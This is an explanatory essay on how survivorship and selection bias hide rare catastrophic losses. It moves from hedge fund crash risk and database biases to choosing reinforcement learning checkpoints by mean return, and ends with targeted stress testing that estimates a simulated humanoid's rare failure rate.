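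Makarov and Plantin propose long-term contracts in which the date of payment depends on the manager's cumulative results. If the date were fixed, a manager would know exactly how long a risk had to stay hidden. The contracts are meant to stop a potentially useful manager from gambling, which is easier than keeping out everyone without skill. A mimic with no real strategy has no alternative to gambling, so their result does not contradict Foster and Young's.

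Noe and Young think that, in their model, only severe personal penalties such as a ban or a prison sentence could deter mimics without tying up skilled managers' money. Skilled managers never fail in the model, but real ones sometimes do through bad luck, so such penalties would frighten off some of the people investors want to hire. A firm can usually only dismiss a manager and withhold pay. Noe and Young therefore put more hope in professional ethics, such as a duty of care to customers, than in bonus design.

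A skilled manager might try to stand out through another feature of the contract, such as a lockup, which stops investors from withdrawing for a set time. Many hedge funds have lockups, and *Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup* reports that these funds do significantly better than those without. In the paper's model, lockups help when investors are unsure of a manager's skill. But Foster and Young's mimic could offer the same lockup without hurting himself, since he expects his fund either to keep a clean record or to be wiped out.

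Disclosure gives investors information that the returns do not contain. A list of holdings would show that the mimic had sold options on the entire fund, and an investor could work out the loss if the event happened. But the trade takes only a day, so a list published at the end of each quarter could miss it. A manager can also create the same risk by trading ordinary shares, as in Lo's second fund, and then the investor needs to know the trading rule. In March 2008 Foster and Young described finding a risk measure that managers cannot get around with derivatives as "an extremely challenging problem".

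Investors can screen out mimics more easily by limiting what a manager may trade. He and Xiong (2008) explain narrow investment mandates partly as a defense against side bets with rare large losses. A mandate that allowed only government bonds would stop the mimic, but it would also rule out a skilled manager who profits from trading options.

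## What hedge fund databases leave out

Hedge fund managers decide for themselves whether to report to commercial databases such as TASS, and the months they leave out are often the ones in which their funds crashed. This makes the databases less useful to an investor who wants to study thousands of funds over a few years instead of waiting 25 years for one to crash. If each of 5,000 funds had a 1% chance of crashing in any month, a single month of complete data would contain about 50 crashes.

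### How a crash drops out of the data

A hedge fund often starts with a little seed money, without reporting its results to any database. According to a draft of *Hedge Funds* (Malkiel and Saha, 2004), if the early results are good, the manager usually lists the fund to attract investors and adds its earlier returns to the database, a practice called backfilling. If they are bad, the fund may never appear. A failing fund also tends to stop reporting several months before it closes, which causes delisting bias. Long-Term Capital Management lost 92% of its capital between October 1997 and October 1998 and reported none of those losses to the databases. Survivorship bias arises when an index or a researcher keeps only the funds that still report.

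Suppose there are 1,000 copies of the crash-prone fund, which gains 0.9% in an ordinary month and has a 1% chance each month of losing half its money. Each copy closes after its first crash. The managers wait two years, then list only the funds that have not crashed and backfill their returns for those two years. Of the funds that crash later, half report the crash and half leave the database without reporting it. After five years, a researcher drops every fund that no longer reports.

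| Data | Funds | Crashes | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that happened | 1,000 | 453 | 0.39% |
| Funds that listed after two clean years | 786 | 239 | 0.62% |
| The same, with half the later crashes unreported | 786 | 119 | 0.76% |
| Funds still reporting after five years | 547 | 0 | 0.90% |

With complete data, the crash-prone funds would have been easy to spot. The first omission alone makes them look slightly better than the steady fund, which averages 0.60% and has no crashes to leave out. Adding more funds under the same rules doesn't help, because their crashes are left out in the same way.

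### How large the biases are

Malkiel and Saha (2005) measured both biases in TASS. Jurek and Stafford (2013), in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, cite their finding that backfilled returns were 7.34 percentage points a year higher than other returns between 1994 and 2003. How much this difference raised the overall average depends on how much of the data managers backfilled. Jurek and Stafford also cite their finding that including defunct funds lowered the average return for 1996 to 2003 by 4.42 points.

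According to the 2004 draft, 604 funds reported current results in 1996, and only 124 of them were left in 2004. The draft put survivorship bias at 3.7 percentage points a year for hedge funds, compared with 1.2 for mutual funds, which have to report.

Later estimates vary. According to LeCompte's summary, a 2011 paper by Kaiser and Haberfelner covering 2002 to 2010 estimated survivorship bias at 2.8 points a year and backfill bias at only 0.7, with another 2.3 for losses after funds stop reporting. That last figure rose as high as 11 points during the crisis. *The Major Data Flaw Skewing Hedge Fund Returns* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2015) quotes a Bloomberg report on a study in which removing the biases halved the industry's average annual return since 1996, from 12.6% to 6.3%. Yang, Havranek and colleagues (2024) compared many earlier studies and found that estimates of hedge funds'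 alpha tend to be lower when researchers adjust for backfilling. They also concluded that the funds' current performance after fees is not reliably different from zero.

The unreported final loss is the hardest part to measure, because researchers usually have to guess it. ThinkAdvisor (2003) describes a study of returns from 1996 to 2002 that tried two guesses. Without backfilled data, the average annual return was 0.11% if funds lost a further 50% after they stopped reporting, and −6.2% if they lost everything.

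Researchers usually correct for backfilling by deleting the first year or so of every fund's returns. *The Fix Is In* (Jorion and Schwarz, 2019) shows that this leaves most of the backfilled returns in place. In the paper's 2017 draft, Jorion and Schwarz found that the correction reduced the share of backfilled returns by only 25%. They recommend deleting everything before the date on which the fund joined the database, but most databases don't give that date.

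Merging databases can inflate average returns. Aggarwal and Jorion (2010), in *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns*, found that TASS had merged with another database and taken over funds that were still operating on March 31, 1999. About 60% of the funds TASS added between April 1999 and November 2001 were therefore probably survivors, which raised the added funds' average returns by more than 5 percentage points a year.

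Databases also leave out some good results, because some successful managers have all the money they want and no reason to advertise. *The Hedge Fund Industry is Bigger (and has Performed Better) Than You Think* (2020) finds that funds that report only to regulators earned much higher returns than funds with public data. But Agarwal, Fos and Jiang (2009) used the shareholdings that management companies disclose to regulators and found no significant difference in performance between funds that report to databases and funds that don't.

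Funds missing from a database can hide the worst results even if the omissions cancel out in the average. In a study summarized by CXO Advisory, the worst tenth of non-reporting funds did 0.56 percentage points a quarter worse than the worst tenth of reporting funds, and the best tenth of non-reporting funds did 0.44 points better than the best tenth of reporting funds. The usual measures of tail risk were also higher for non-reporting funds. An investor who relies on a database might therefore estimate the industry's average return fairly well but underestimate the chance of ruin.

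### How survival imitates skill

*Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that removing failed funds from the data can make luck look like lasting skill. Suppose there are 100 calm funds, which gain or lose 1% a year with equal probability, and 100 wild funds, which gain or lose 20%. No manager has any skill, and a fund that loses 20% closes and disappears from the data. After two years, all the calm funds and about 25 wild ones remain, and those 25 gained 20% in both years. Riskier funds then appear to earn more, and the best funds of the first year appear to be the best of the second.

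*J Shape of Performance Persistence* explains that the illusion arises because some funds' returns vary more than others'. When the risk is a hidden crash, past returns don't show the difference in risk, because a crash-prone fund's returns have varied only as much as the steady fund's if it hasn't crashed yet.

In their draft, Malkiel and Saha checked whether winning funds kept winning. Of 156 funds that beat the median in 1995, 80 did so again in 1996. Over the whole period to 2003, a winner's chance of repeating was about even, so picking the previous year's better funds would have helped little.

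### The history of a market that survived

Survival can also bias the record of a whole stock market. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, examined what happens when researchers study only markets or securities that lasted. This selection distorts the entire history, including years when nothing was close to failing.

Suppose a market moves one step up or down each decade with equal probability and closes for good if it falls two steps below its starting point. Over four decades there are 16 equally likely sequences of moves, and the market survives in ten of them. In those ten, it rises 70% of the time in each of the first two decades and 60% of the time in each of the last two. It ends an average of 1.2 steps higher in those ten sequences, although the average change across all 16 is zero.

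The early decades benefit most because a market that starts near failure has to move away from it to survive. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross also find that average returns are higher near the beginning of a surviving market's history than near the end. Tests on such a history are therefore biased toward finding that past returns predict later ones, even when they don't. Among surviving securities, total risk and observed return also appear related when they are not. This resembles the wild funds, where the riskiest survivors needed the most luck.

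Researchers disagree about how much survivorship bias matters for American shares. Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, argued that the bias is probably small, because a large one would require an unrealistically high chance of the market failing. Van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor?*, used data from other countries and attributed about a third of the past century's equity premium (the extra return of shares over safe assets) to survivorship. Part of that third came from crashes that didn't happen, and the rest came from changes in share prices as investors revised their estimate of the danger.

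Li and Xu's objection is weaker for hedge funds. About four-fifths of the funds reporting in 1996 had stopped reporting by 2004. Some had only closed to new investors, but failure was not rare.

### Returns that look like crash insurance

Jurek and Stafford tested whether a simple put-selling strategy could reproduce the returns of hedge fund indexes from 1996 to 2010. Each month, they sold one put on the S&P 500 with about seven weeks to expiry and bought it back a month later. They tried four versions, with average strikes from 4% to 13% below the market, and chose the leverage of each so that its average return matched the hedge fund index's average return before fees.

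In one example, the S&P 500 stood at 636.02 on January 31, 1996. The strategy sold a put with a strike of 610 for $2.375, backed by $301.78 of capital, half the amount needed to cover the largest possible loss. On February 29 it bought the put back for $1.875. The $0.50 profit plus $1.315 in interest gave a return of 0.6% for the month. Lo's Capital Decimation Partners used about three and a half times as much leverage as the version Jurek and Stafford preferred.

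All four versions followed the main index closely, including its losses in 1998 and 2008. They were built to match its average return, so a test on separate periods is more informative. Jurek and Stafford set up the strategies with data up to June 2003 and checked them against the next seven and a half years. The put strategies matched the average returns of 11 of 12 indexes of equity-related hedge funds and beat the twelfth. Combinations of standard stock and bond factors fell short of the 12 indexes by 2.1 to 8.8 points a year. The put strategies did much worse at matching funds that trade currencies and commodities.

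This match does not prove that the funds sold puts. Funds that bet on company mergers, for example, also lose money in a falling market, because more deals collapse. When Jurek and Stafford added put returns to the standard factors in a regression, the puts had no reliable effect of their own. The hedge fund indexes also contain the biases described above, so the put strategies matched returns that were probably higher than investors received.

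### Do funds with more crash risk earn more?

Two studies ranked individual funds by their exposure to crashes and compared what they earned afterwards. In *Tail risk in hedge funds*, Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2017) took each fund's two worst months in a two-year window and calculated what share of them were also among the stock market's two worst. They multiplied that share by the ratio of the fund's average loss in its two worst months to the market's average loss in its own two worst. For example, a fund would score 1 if its worst months were September and October 2008, the same as the market's, and its losses were equally large.

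In *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, Jiang and Kelly (2012) estimated each month's crash risk from extreme daily falls in individual American shares. They then measured how each fund's returns had moved with that risk over the previous two years. This method can reveal some of a fund's exposure before the fund suffers a crash.

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Jiang and Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Funds | 6,281 equity-oriented funds from four databases | 6,252 funds from TASS |
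| Period | 1996–2012 | 1994–2009 |
| Next month's average return, most exposed group | 1.17% | 0.85% |
| Next month's average return, least exposed group | 0.49% | 0.36% |
| Gap after adjusting for seven common risk factors | 4.7 points a year | about 6 points a year |

In Agarwal and colleagues' data, returns did not rise steadily with exposure. Funds with low positive scores earned slightly less than those with a score of zero, and the group with the highest scores accounted for most of the gap. A fund's score was higher if its returns resembled those from selling puts, or if it held shares that tend to fall sharply in a crash.

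In Jiang and Kelly's study, the funds most exposed to crashes had an average monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.22, compared with 0.10 for the least exposed. An investor who ranked funds by that ratio would have tended to choose the most exposed ones.

The exposure also seems to last. Jiang and Kelly studied 603 funds that survived the 1998 crisis and were still operating in June 2007. For each percentage point a fund lost in late 1998, it did 0.56 points worse between July 2007 and December 2008. With controls for the fund's size, age, fees and other characteristics, the figure was 0.37. The test leaves out funds destroyed in the 1998 crisis, so it can't show what happened to the most exposed funds.

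### Fair pay or missing losses?

Both studies cover 1998 and 2008, and the exposed funds still earned more on average. The extra return may fairly compensate investors for losing money when other investments are also doing badly. Jiang and Kelly interpret much of it as payment for selling "disaster insurance". If so, a high past return is a poor sign of skill, but an investor who can bear the losses isn't making a mistake by choosing such a fund.

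Jurek and Stafford calculated the fair return for an endowment that puts 35% or 50% of its money into hedge funds. Under the standard model, which accounts only for how closely a fund follows the market on average, such an investor should require about 3% a year above the safe rate. Allowing for the shape of the losses and the size of the holding raises this to between 6.9% and 8.7%. Hedge fund investors earned a little over 6%, which is not reliably different from the required return. By this estimate, the returns that looked like skill were roughly fair compensation for the risk, or slightly less.

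Jurek and Stafford found that sellers of puts earned somewhat more than most investors should have required. That estimate depends on how bad a crash can be, which 15 years of data can't establish. They note that the investors who set option prices may expect worse crashes than the model assumes.

One more crash would have shrunk the gap Jiang and Kelly found considerably, but probably would not have reversed it. A gap of 6 points a year over the 14 years in which they ranked funds adds up to 84 points. If the exposed funds had lost 50 points more than the others in another crisis during that period, the gap would have fallen to about 2.4 points a year. Two such crises would have made it slightly negative.

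Unreported final losses could matter as much. If the most exposed fifth of funds bore three-fifths of the 2.3 points a year in Kaiser and Haberfelner's estimate, and the other funds shared the rest evenly, the losses would cancel nearly all of the 6-point gap. If all funds bore the losses equally, the gap would not change. Agarwal and colleagues report that their result holds when they account for returns at delisting, which makes missing losses a less likely explanation for the whole gap. But the databases don't include these losses, so a researcher has to find another source for them or assume their size.

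The two studies also dealt with backfilling by deleting the first 12 or 18 months of each fund's returns, the kind of correction that Jorion and Schwarz found inadequate. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis on a subset of TASS funds, using only returns from after the listing date, and got a similar result.

There is strong evidence that many equity hedge funds are exposed to crashes and that the most exposed have earned more. But it is too limited to show whether the higher returns compensate for the risk, because that depends on the frequency and size of losses that are either very rare or missing from the databases.

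Data on funds' holdings could provide some of the missing information. Every quarter, large managers in the United States must report the shares they hold and the options they have bought. But they don't have to report the most useful details, which are the options they have sold and the strike and expiry of the ones they own, so an investor couldn't use these filings to repeat the stress test that exposed Lo's first fund.

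## Picking reinforcement learning seeds and checkpoints by mean return

Unlike hedge fund investors, who depend on voluntary reports, reinforcement learning researchers can see every result and repeat any test. But they often choose a policy after testing it for only a few episodes. A developer typically trains several copies of an agent with different seeds, saves checkpoints during each run, tests every checkpoint and keeps the one with the highest mean return. Ten seeds with 20 checkpoints each give 200 candidates, so testing each for even ten episodes takes 2,000 episodes.

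Developers compare checkpoints because an agent can get much worse partway through training and then recover. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* describes three selection rules that are built into software libraries and that users often apply without noticing. Stable Baselines3 returns the last policy by default. Sample Factory and RL Games return the policy with the best average over recent training episodes, though earlier versions of the policy may have played some of those episodes. Stable Baselines3 can also test the policy at regular intervals in separate episodes and return the version with the highest mean. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers choosing among several trained models usually take the one with the highest mean score, and less often the one with the highest single score.

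### Unstated rules and small tests

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), on training language models with automatically checked answers, notes that most papers in its area don't state their rule for choosing checkpoints, though it gives no count. When its scores were recalculated using peak checkpoints instead of the checkpoint at a fixed point in training, they rose by about 1.7 points for its own methods and 2.0 for competing methods. The main rankings stayed the same, but several methods less than a point apart switched order.

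Papers that give details vary widely in how much they test. *Best Policy Tracking* uses five episodes per policy. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compares six checkpoints on a development set of 150 examples. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) saves 16 checkpoints per training run and tests each in 768 episodes of a text-based household game. *PragReST* (2026) saves a checkpoint after every training update and scores each on 100 examples per section of its task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, warns against choosing a checkpoint on a sample of 36, where the margin of error is ±16.3 percentage points. It recommends 500 samples, which reduce the margin to ±4.4 points.

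Those margins apply to a success rate near 50%. For a disaster that hasn't happened yet, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, however small the sample. The rule for quiet months, that $n$ clean results leave open any rate up to roughly $3/n$, works better but sets the limit too high when $n$ is small. The exact limit at 95% confidence is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

A policy with no disasters in ten episodes may therefore still fail in up to 26% of episodes, and a policy with none in 100 may still fail in up to 3%.

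| Tests per candidate | Source | Disaster rate that a clean record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | *Best Policy Tracking* | 45% |
| 36 | *What Broke & Why*, as too small | 8% |
| 150 | *Learning after Execution* | 2% |
| 500 | *What Broke & Why*, as sufficient | 0.6% |
| 768 | *A Few Teacher Steps* | 0.4% |

The last figure is too optimistic if some games are more dangerous than others. The 768 episodes consist of eight attempts at each of 96 games. If a policy either always or never fails in a given game, seeing no failures in 768 episodes provides only as much evidence as 96 tests, and the failure rate could still be 3%.

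The bounds also assume that the developer picked the policy before seeing its record. If all 200 candidates have a 26% chance of disaster per episode, about ten of them will complete ten episodes without one. A developer who selects for a disaster-free record will choose one of those ten.

### A short route past a trap

A trained agent can earn a good-times premium without deceiving anyone. Suppose an agent must steer a robot across a grid. The agent receives 100 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for every step. The short route takes ten steps and passes a trap, and the long route takes 20 steps and avoids it. On the short route, the agent slips into the trap in 1% of episodes, which breaks the robot and gives a return of −2,000.

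The short route returns 90 in an ordinary episode and the long route 80. The true means are

$$0.99 \times 90 - 0.01 \times 2{,}000 = 69.1$$

for the short route and 80 for the long one. The premium of 10 comes from the step cost, which rewards speed in every episode, while caution pays only in the rare episode when the agent would otherwise have fallen. The same thing can happen whenever a safety margin costs time or energy, for example if a delivery robot has to slow down at blind corners.

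Different seeds can produce both kinds of policy. Clary and colleagues explain that unlucky starting values or early random actions can leave an agent stuck in a local optimum, a way of acting that small changes don't improve. Suppose four of eight seeds settle on the short route and four on the long one. If the developer tests each policy in five episodes, the winner will almost certainly take the short route. With 100 episodes each, any given short-route policy has only a 37% chance of never falling, but there is still an 84% chance that at least one of the four never falls and wins. With 500 episodes each, a short-route policy can win despite two falls, and one of the four wins 41% of the time.

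Training should remove some of this danger. If an agent takes the short route 10,000 times in training, it will fall about 100 times and may learn to go around. It is more likely to keep the short route if falls are much rarer than 1%, or if the penalty in training is smaller than the real damage. If the simulator leaves out the trap, neither training nor testing in it will show the problem.

Some scoring rules also ignore the size of a loss. *RACE* (2026), on choosing robot checkpoints, defines the usual measure as the probability of reaching a successful state within the time limit. A robot that runs out of time and one that breaks itself both score zero. Suppose the long route fails only by running out of time, in 3% of episodes, and the short route fails only by breaking the robot, in 1%. The short route has the higher true success rate, 99% against 97%, so more testing would make the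 developer more confident in it.

This matters for language-model agents too, because many of their episodes end in ordinary failure. In *Credit Where It Matters*, the best version of the smaller model completed about 25% of a standard set of terminal tasks. If such an agent occasionally deleted a user's files, those episodes would score zero, the same as ordinary failures. The paper reports a spread of one percentage point over three rounds of testing, but every round tested the same checkpoint, and a model trained from a new seed could differ by more.

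### How much selection inflates scores

Clary and colleagues trained agents on five Atari video games, using three algorithms and ten seeds for each combination, and recorded 100 games from each trained agent. The average often described an agent's play poorly. On Q\*bert, agents trained with one algorithm averaged about 2,425 points, but their scores clustered in two groups, and scores near the average were among the rarest. The researchers argued that choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to favor agents whose results vary a lot, but they did not measure the size of this bias. They advised examining the whole distribution of scores. However, if a short-route policy has no falls in the recorded games, it scores exactly 90 every time, and its distribution would look ideal.

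*Best Policy Tracking* tested the selection rules using PPO, a standard training algorithm, on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each. It compared the last policy, the best policy according to training data and the best policy according to separate five-episode tests, using 500 episodes to estimate every policy's true return. Selecting by the separate tests gave a better policy than either alternative in about two-thirds of comparisons. When performance had fallen far below its earlier peak, it did so in at least 92% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

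Five episodes can be enough to detect ordinary ups and downs. The researchers tried several numbers of episodes and chose five because it gave the most accurate selections on average. With a fixed testing budget, running fewer episodes per policy lets a developer test more policies and catch brief peaks, but it also makes rare failures harder to see.

In language models, choosing checkpoints more carefully sometimes improves performance only slightly. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied models that learn from example answers instead of rewards. Accuracy typically differed by 3.5 percentage points between the best and worst checkpoints in a training run. Across 60 training runs on mathematics, increasing the number of validation questions from 32 to about 310 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on separate test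 questions by 0.32 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56). But the checkpoint chosen with the larger set beat the final one by only 0.01 points (interval −0.33 to 0.35). Twelve new training runs on common-sense questions also showed a benefit from more validation data but no clear gain over the final checkpoint.

Selection inflates scores far more when a program repeatedly chooses changes to itself. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the highest-scoring one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test items. They also scored the results on 600 items the loop never used.

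They fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran four combinations of model and task with eight seeds each. When the loop selected on 16 items, its final score exceeded the accuracy on the 600 unused items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, most proposals made the instructions worse. On a task of sorting bank customers' questions, loops with 16 items showed an average gain of 12.5 points, while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

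GEPA, an existing program for improving instructions, had the same problem. The table gives its average results with 16 validation items.

| Task | Gain on the validation items | Gain on 600 unused items |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions (TREC) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' questions (Banking77) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

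A larger selection set made the reported gains more accurate but didn't always lead to better instructions. In the preregistered loops, increasing the set from 16 to 256 items raised the real gain on question classification from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model, but made no clear difference in school mathematics. Stricter rules for accepting a change did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher.

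These experiments all measure ordinary noise, and none was designed to count rare disasters. Even in the 500-episode reference in *Best Policy Tracking*, a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance per episode would have a 61% chance of never appearing. The language-model tests mark each answer right or wrong, so a terrible answer lowers the score no more than a slightly wrong number does.

Hu and Tang report rare catastrophic rewrites among the proposals, which lowered accuracy on many items at once. A small test set has a good chance of catching such a rewrite, but little chance of catching instructions that work almost every time and cause a disaster in one case out of a thousand. The experiments therefore show that selection by observed average is common and inflates scores, but not how often it leads developers to choose a policy with rare ruinous losses that testing missed.

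### Averages that leave out the worst runs

Reports of reinforcement learning results sometimes exclude disasters that researchers observed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended using the interquartile mean to compare algorithms when there are only a few training runs. This measure drops the best and worst quarters of the runs but still uses more of the data than the median does.

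But it can reverse a comparison when bad runs are rare. Suppose one algorithm always learns the short route and another always learns the long one. A researcher trains each with 20 seeds and scores every run by its average over ten episodes. The 200 short-route episodes have an 87% chance of including at least one fall, and a single fall brings the plain mean below 80. The plain mean therefore favors the short route only 13% of the time.

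The short route has the higher interquartile mean 99% of the time. Typically about two of the 20 runs contain a fall, and both are in the lowest quarter, which the calculation excludes. The long route can win only if at least six runs contain a fall. The interquartile mean measures how well the middle half of the runs performed, as intended, but it is a poor guide for someone who must deploy one of the policies and bear the consequences of its failures.

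Agarwal and colleagues also recommended plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which would show the bad runs. *Best Policy Tracking* summarizes its 30 seeds by median and interquartile range, which can hide the worst seven.

Some selection rules focus on weak results instead. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes scoring each checkpoint on the hardest examples from recent training, for instance the hardest 3%, as identified by the model's uncertainty. This can expose a weakness that the overall mean hides, but it may miss cases where the model is confident and badly wrong, and it cannot include cases that never came up in training.

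Like CVaR, the TD7 algorithm described in *Best Policy Tracking* gives special weight to bad episodes. It compares checkpoints by their lowest episode return. In the grid with eight seeds, this would reduce the chance of choosing the short route after 500 episodes per policy from 41% to about 3%, because a single fall would rule a policy out. After five episodes per policy it would hardly help, because most short-route policies would not have fallen yet and their lowest return would be 90, compared with 80 for the long route.

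### Testing the winner again

A developer can correct an inflated score by testing the chosen policy on fresh episodes. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items the loop had not used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 percentage points. The test took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 items uses on its candidates. The remaining error was as large as a typical gain, and they estimated that measuring gains of a few points would take several hundred fresh items.

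Running more seeds can have a similar effect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), only one method succeeded with all three seeds in an initial trial, where success meant reaching at least 20% accuracy on the test equations. The researchers therefore expanded its trial to eight seeds, and six succeeded. Three successes out of three were consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%, so two failures in eight are not surprising.

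Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used fresh seeds to check the results of a search for reward functions, the rules for which events earn an agent points. Two search methods each tried 120 reward functions on two grid puzzles, training agents with three seeds per puzzle. Metoyer then retrained agents on the best three functions from each method, using ten fresh seeds per puzzle. All three finalists from the more elaborate method scored lower than before, with the leader falling from 0.707 to 0.587 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three finalists from random search all scored higher than before and overtook them. The winner's curse could explain the falls but not the rises. The two sets of seeds may have differed in difficulty, but Metoyer did not test this.

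Metoyer's next experiment shows that retesting on fresh seeds can miss even common failures. The reward function had been selected in puzzles where an agent could not reset its own needs to collect reward. When Metoyer added a free action that did this, the average score of agents trained on that reward function fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and agents solved the puzzle on only 4 of 20 seeds instead of all 20. Retesting in the original puzzles would not have revealed this failure with any number of seeds, because the action that caused it did not exist there.

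A fresh test may also miss a rare failure. If the developer picks a short-route policy and tests it in 64 new episodes, there is a 53% chance that it never falls and gets the same misleading score of 90. If the policy fell once in 1,000 episodes instead of once in 100, even 100 new episodes would include no falls 90% of the time.

The true means of the two routes differ by 10.9 points. The developer would need about 1,500 episodes for that difference to be twice the standard error of the short route's average, and the policy would fall about 15 times during those episodes. The falls would be harmless in a simulator but would break 15 robots in a laboratory. *RACE* avoids such tests by ranking robot checkpoints using each policy's predictions on recordings of successful runs. But those recordings contain no falls, so they provide little evidence of how a policy would act in situations that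 arise only after something has gone wrong.

Testing the runner-up after a failure doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the developer runs each of the eight policies for ten episodes, then tests the winner on 100 new ones. If it falls, the developer discards it and tests the next policy in the ranking. The runner-up usually takes the short route too, and the developer ends up with a short-route policy about 80% of the time.

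Combining the results of policies that behave alike works better. If the developer tests every policy in 100 episodes and averages all 400 results for each route, the short route comes out ahead only 9% of the time, compared with 84% when the developer picks the best single policy. But the developer has to know which policies take the same route. This is easy to see on a grid, but much harder to tell for neural networks that control a robot's joints, because two networks can produce similar movements and still fail under different conditions.

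## Fifty humanoid controllers and the search for their failures

A developer can test each controller in the situations where it is most likely to fail, instead of pooling results across controllers. This is a stress test, like repricing Lo's first fund after a 20% fall in the market, which gave the size of the loss but not its probability. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed a stress test for trained agents that also estimates how often they fail, and used it to choose among 50 checkpoints.

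Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet. Every episode starts from one of about 60 million standing poses, and the agent earns more reward the higher it holds its head. If the head drops below 70 centimeters, the episode ends with a large penalty. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, the agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes (the median of five agents). A developer who tested it in 10,000 random episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls. Even in a test as long as the training, that chance would be about 7%.

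### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

To find the dangerous poses, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network that takes a starting pose and predicts the chance of a fall. The network needs many examples of falls, but the finished agent would fall only about three times in 300,000 episodes. The agent had fallen much more often earlier in its training, when it was less skilled and the training procedure added random noise to its movements so that it would try new ones.

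The researchers therefore used the last 200,000 training episodes. They trained the predictor to tell whether the agent fell in each episode from the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of noise. Collecting these data took no extra work because training had already produced them. Someone who has a finished agent but not its training records could not use this method.

To search for a failure, the program draws 10,000 poses at random, picks the one with the highest predicted risk and runs an episode from it. If the agent stays up, the program repeats the process with another 10,000 poses. Ranking poses takes much less computation than simulating episodes. In the median case, the search needed 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

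Picking the highest of 10,000 predictions did little harm here, though it could easily produce a winner's curse. The median fell to 11 episodes when the researchers picked from 100,000 poses and rose to 173 when they picked from only 1,000.

### Correcting for the choice of tests

The agent falls far more often in these tests than it would in ordinary use, so the share of tests that end in a fall overstates its failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to results from situations that the tester chose more often than they would normally occur. If $P(x)$ is the ordinary probability of starting from pose $x$ and $Q(x)$ is its probability in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

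$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\, c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the agent falls in test $t$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that 1% of poses are awkward, that the agent falls from 1% of those, and that it never falls from the others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of including no falls. If the developer instead takes half of the 1,000 tests from the awkward poses, about five will end in a fall. Each fall has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is

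$$\frac{5 \times 0.02}{1{,}000} = 0.0001,$$

which is the true rate.

The estimate is unbiased however the tester chooses poses, as long as every pose that can lead to a fall has some chance of selection. A poor predictor only makes the estimate less precise. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least if the tester selects each pose with probability proportional to its ordinary probability times the square root of its risk. A pose that is 100 times as risky as another equally common pose should therefore get ten times as many tests.

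They also tested their methods on a simulated racing car, which fails when it hits a wall. The table gives the number of episodes each method needed. The target for the failure rate was an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| | Random testing | Targeted testing |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: find one fall | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |
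| Car: find one crash | 1,000 | 5 |
| Car: estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |

Estimating the failure rate takes far more episodes than finding one failure, because the estimate has to account for all the ways the agent fails. To find a failure quickly, a tester can keep returning to the most dangerous poses.

### Choosing among the 50 checkpoints

Uesato and colleagues then took 50 checkpoints of the humanoid, evenly spaced over its training except for the earliest part, when it fell very often. They estimated each checkpoint's failure rate by random testing and by targeted testing. At every stage of the tests, they picked the checkpoint with the lowest estimated failure rate, breaking ties at random.

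After about 500,000 random episodes (10,000 per checkpoint), 36 of the 50 checkpoints had never fallen. The developer could only guess which of the 36 was safest. Even a checkpoint that falls once in 30,000 episodes has a 72% chance of not falling in 10,000.

Targeted testing soon found falls in the weaker checkpoints, which were then eliminated. The policy it selected went more than three times as many episodes between falls as the one selected by random testing, based on failure rates averaged over five seeds.

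To judge the choices, the researchers ran each checkpoint through 160,000 random episodes. The 8 million episodes took 231 days of processor time. Only two checkpoints never fell. The researchers assumed a failure rate of 1 in 160,000 for those two, so the policy chosen by targeted testing may have been better than they reported.

The last checkpoint would not have been a safe alternative, because robustness rose and fell during training. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the agent saw too few falls late in training to learn from them.

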